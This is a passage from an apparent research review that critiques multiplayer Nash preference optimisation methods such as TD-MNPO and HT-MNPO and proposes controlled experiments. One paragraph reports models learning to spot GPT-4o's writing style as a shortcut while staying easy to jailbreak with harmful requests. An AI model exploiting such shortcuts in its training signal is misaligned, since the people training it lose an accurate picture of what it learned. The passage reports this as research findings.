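The main experiment therefore compares ways of optimising a reward model. It may show that TD-MNPO does this well, but it provides no evidence for the paper's conclusion that multiplayer methods "better capture heterogeneous human preferences". A preference model compares two responses directly and could produce cycles. The published code also supports labelling by a preference model, as the GitHub account smiles724 notes in *MNPO Training Pipeline*, so running the experiment with one would need little new software.

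### Adding judges along with players

HT-MNPO, the other version of the method, comes closer to testing varied preferences. It trains several models side by side, each with its own judge. Wu and colleagues used three reward models and compared three-player training with two-player training on AlpacaEval 2, averaging the two-player results over the possible partners.

| Players | ArmoRM as judge | Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge | Athene-RM-8B as judge |
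|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55.43 | 54.25 | 55.71 |
| Three | 57.63 | 56.01 | 59.64 |
| Gain | 2.20 | 1.76 | 3.93 |

Each new player brings a new judge and another model in training, so the gains can't be credited to the number of players alone.

With ArmoRM as its only judge, TD-MNPO scored 57.27. Adding a second player with a different judge gave a lower score, 55.43. Adding a third raised it to 57.63, which is 0.36 points above TD-MNPO for roughly three times the training. For this judge at least, there is no sign that using several judges and models is worth the extra training.

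The model with Athene as judge has the best AlpacaEval 2 score of any Gemma model in the paper. The other players might explain this score, or Athene's judgments might match GPT-5-mini's more closely. A TD-MNPO run with Athene as the only judge would distinguish the two explanations.

Even a real gain need not come from competition. In HT-MNPO, each model writes both responses in its training pairs, and its own judge compares them. The other models affect it only as anchors in the loss. A model judged by ArmoRM is therefore drawn towards models trained with Skywork and Athene, and ends up with a blend of what the three judges reward. Training one model on the average of the three reward scores might have the same effect with less compute.

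### Nobody measured the guarantee

A small duality gap would certify that a policy is close to equilibrium, as the survey by Cai and colleagues points out, but Wu and colleagues report no estimate of the gap for their models. They also don't report worst-case win rates, matches between the trained models, or any measure of how varied the responses are. In their conference abstract, they claim better results in "mixed-policy evaluation scenarios", but their win rates are against fixed reference answers. A model can do better than another against a fixed opponent and still lose to it in a direct comparison, as Zhou and colleagues found with MPO and Nash-MD.

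The full duality gap can't be computed for a language model, but a lower bound is easy to derive. If 65 responses to a prompt are drawn from the same model, each is equally likely to have the highest ArmoRM score. A rival that draws 64 responses and gives the best one therefore beats a single response 64 times in 65, a win rate of 98.5%, if there are no exact ties. Without a KL penalty, the duality gap is therefore at least 0.97 for INPO, TD-MNPO and any other model whose responses vary in score.

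So both methods are far from the equilibrium of the game that has no penalty and a judge that always picks the higher score. A more useful test would limit the rival. For example, an experimenter could train an attacker against each finished model, with the same judge and a fixed amount of computing, and compare how often the attackers win.

### An opponent that looks for weak spots

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* comes closest to independently testing whether the choice of opponent matters. It cites MNPO but does not run it, and compares INPO with a new method, DENPO, which adds a second policy to the training. In the underlying theory, this *explorer* produces responses about which the existing data provide little information, so comparisons with them reveal badly learned parts of the game. DENPO updates the explorer every round, using an approximation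 that takes less compute.

The theoretical motivation is a game in which INPO fails because it samples only from its current policy. If a good response is rare enough, the model never generates it and so never learns that it wins. The number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially as the KL penalty $\beta$ shrinks, roughly as $e^{1/(4\beta)}$. At the experiment's default $\beta$ of 0.0025, this would be $e^{100}$. INPO nevertheless gained 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds, so the constructed game is a poor predictor of how INPO performs on ordinary chat prompts.

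With the default step size, DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO on all four measures. It did better with larger steps, which harmed INPO. Each method had four step sizes to choose from, and the best versions compare as follows:

| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as grader | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, default steps | 53.69 ± 0.38 | 50.83 ± 1.85 |
| DENPO, steps eight times larger | 58.33 ± 1.00 | 55.10 ± 2.17 |

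This is better evidence than the MNPO comparison, because the standard deviations cover separate training runs and both methods had the same number of settings. However, the explorer may not be the reason for DENPO's advantage, because DENPO also adds a loss term that keeps the new policy close to its own recent responses. This stabilising term could be responsible for much of the advantage, which appears only with large steps. The judge was again a single reward model, so this experiment didn't involve cycles either.

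### Whose responses to compare

TD-MNPO's older checkpoints never generate responses. Other studies that changed the source of the responses in the training pairs found much larger effects than the differences between INPO and TD-MNPO.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with stored responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset that draws on 17 different models. They had one preference model, PairRM, label both sets, so the judge was the same. They then trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores, rounded to whole points:

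| Responses in the training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| Stored | 28 | 21 | 6 |
| Own | 34 | 14 | 4 |
| Stored, then stored | 28 | 24 | 6 |
| Stored, then own | 41 | 33 | 5 |
| Own, then stored | 36 | 22 | 6 |
| Own, then own | 45 | 19 | 6 |

After one round, Llama gained about three times as much from its own responses as from the stored ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the stored responses as from its own. Zephyr did best with the stored responses first and its own second, and the reverse order scored 11 points lower. Phi-2, the smallest model, hardly improved with either.

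Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. Early on, a model benefits from varied responses because its own don't yet cover what people might prefer. Later, response quality matters more, and the model's own responses are better. The explanation fits Llama and Zephyr well. But the three models differ in size, design and previous training, so other explanations are possible.

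Like Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it had already had extensive chat training, so it would probably also learn most from its own responses. This supports the way TD-MNPO collects its data and gives reason to doubt that adding responses from outside models would help Gemma much. A less trained model might benefit from starting with them.

Variety can also do harm. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, each time on 10,000 prompts, and changed only the source of the responses. In one condition, the model in training wrote all the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the responses came from a pool of 6 or 11 models, and a reward model again chose among them. In the rest, a stronger model such as GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model in training wrote the rejected one.

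The source made almost no difference on general benchmarks. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B and were all 0.63 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures don't show the improvement in general performance that the paper's abstract attributes to multi-model data.

Safety training gave different results. The experimenters sent the trained models 100 harmful requests designed to get past their safeguards and counted how often GPT-4o rated the reply as fully harmful. Models trained on their own responses were the safest in every family. Those trained on pools came next, and those trained on pairs with a stronger model did worst.

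The likely reason is that the model learned to recognise which response GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o always wrote the preferred response, so differences in style were enough to tell the two apart, and Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do so easily. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the model remained easy to attack. When both responses come from the model being trained, they share a style, so it has to learn from their content.

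A model trained against a strong outside opponent that always wins learns to imitate that opponent's style. TD-MNPO and HT-MNPO avoid this problem because both responses come from the model itself. The preference-pair method of Hahn and colleagues is more prone to it, since the winner and loser can come from different models. But the winner isn't fixed in advance, so the method is more like the pools than the pairs with GPT-4o.

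These studies don't show whether earlier checkpoints make better opponents than the current model. Researchers often group the two together. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for example, counts data from either the current policy or a recent checkpoint as "on-policy". A test of historical opponents would have to separate them.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start from INPO and change one thing at a time. This is difficult because an opponent's responses can enter training either as competition, which determines how good the model's own responses look, or as examples for the model to imitate. To study competition alone, the experiment would always train on two responses from the current model. The judge would use the opponents' responses only to measure the win rate of each of these two, and the difference between the win rates would be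 the target in the loss. Wu and colleagues start from this loss before they replace the win rates with a constant.

The main conditions would then be:

| Condition | Opponents that set the win rates | Anchors | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Current model | Current and starting model | One reward model |
| Different anchor | Current model | Current model and previous checkpoint | One reward model |
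| Past opponents | Current model and earlier checkpoints | Current and starting model | One reward model |
| Outside opponents | Current model and several other models | Current and starting model | One reward model |
| Varied judges | Current model | Current and starting model | One of three reward models, picked at random for each comparison |

The experimenter should also test both kinds of varied opponents with the varied judges. With a single reward model, responses rank in the same order against every pool of opponents, so an experiment that varied the opponents but kept ArmoRM as the only judge would not show the effect the theory describes.

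Producing a cycle takes at least three reward models if they have equal weight, because with two, a majority for one response over another requires both to agree. With three, cycles are possible but may be rare. If the three rankings were unrelated, one in 18 sets of three responses would form a cycle, and real reward models agree more often than unrelated rankings would. It would make sense to measure how often cycles occur first, then report results separately for the prompts that have them.

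Testing whether the number of opponents matters requires a separate experiment with the total number of comparisons fixed. It could compare one, two and four different outside models of similar strength, since copies of one model would only add samples. Testing the win-against-all rule would require another condition, in which one simulated user picks the best response from a whole group.

A comparison of opponents must also keep the rule for forming pairs the same. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes datasets by whether both responses come from the same source, and by whether a reward model picks the winner or the stronger source always wins. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of building pairs for DPO and found that DPO worked best when the losing response's reward was about two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of eight responses is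 on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of a hundred is 2.5 below. So a condition that samples more responses and always uses the worst as the losing response would change the training pairs as well as the opponents.

Every condition should have the same number of settings to try, and the setting should be chosen using prompts that are not in the final evaluation. The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With a standard deviation of two points, detecting a true difference of 1.18 points 80% of the time takes about 45 runs per condition. Detecting a difference of 4.23 points on Arena-Hard would take about five.

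The final evaluation should include direct matches between the trained models, attackers trained against each model, a judge not used in training, and measures of variety and safety. A model could become harder to beat without doing better against AlpacaEval 2's reference answers, so that benchmark alone could fail to show the improvement.

The question about anchors takes much less compute to answer. Because INPO and three-player TD-MNPO can share their first two rounds, an experimenter could train those rounds once and run the third round twice from the result, once with the starting model as the anchor and once with the previous checkpoint. Variation from the first two rounds would affect both versions equally, so this comparison should need fewer runs than one between separately trained models.
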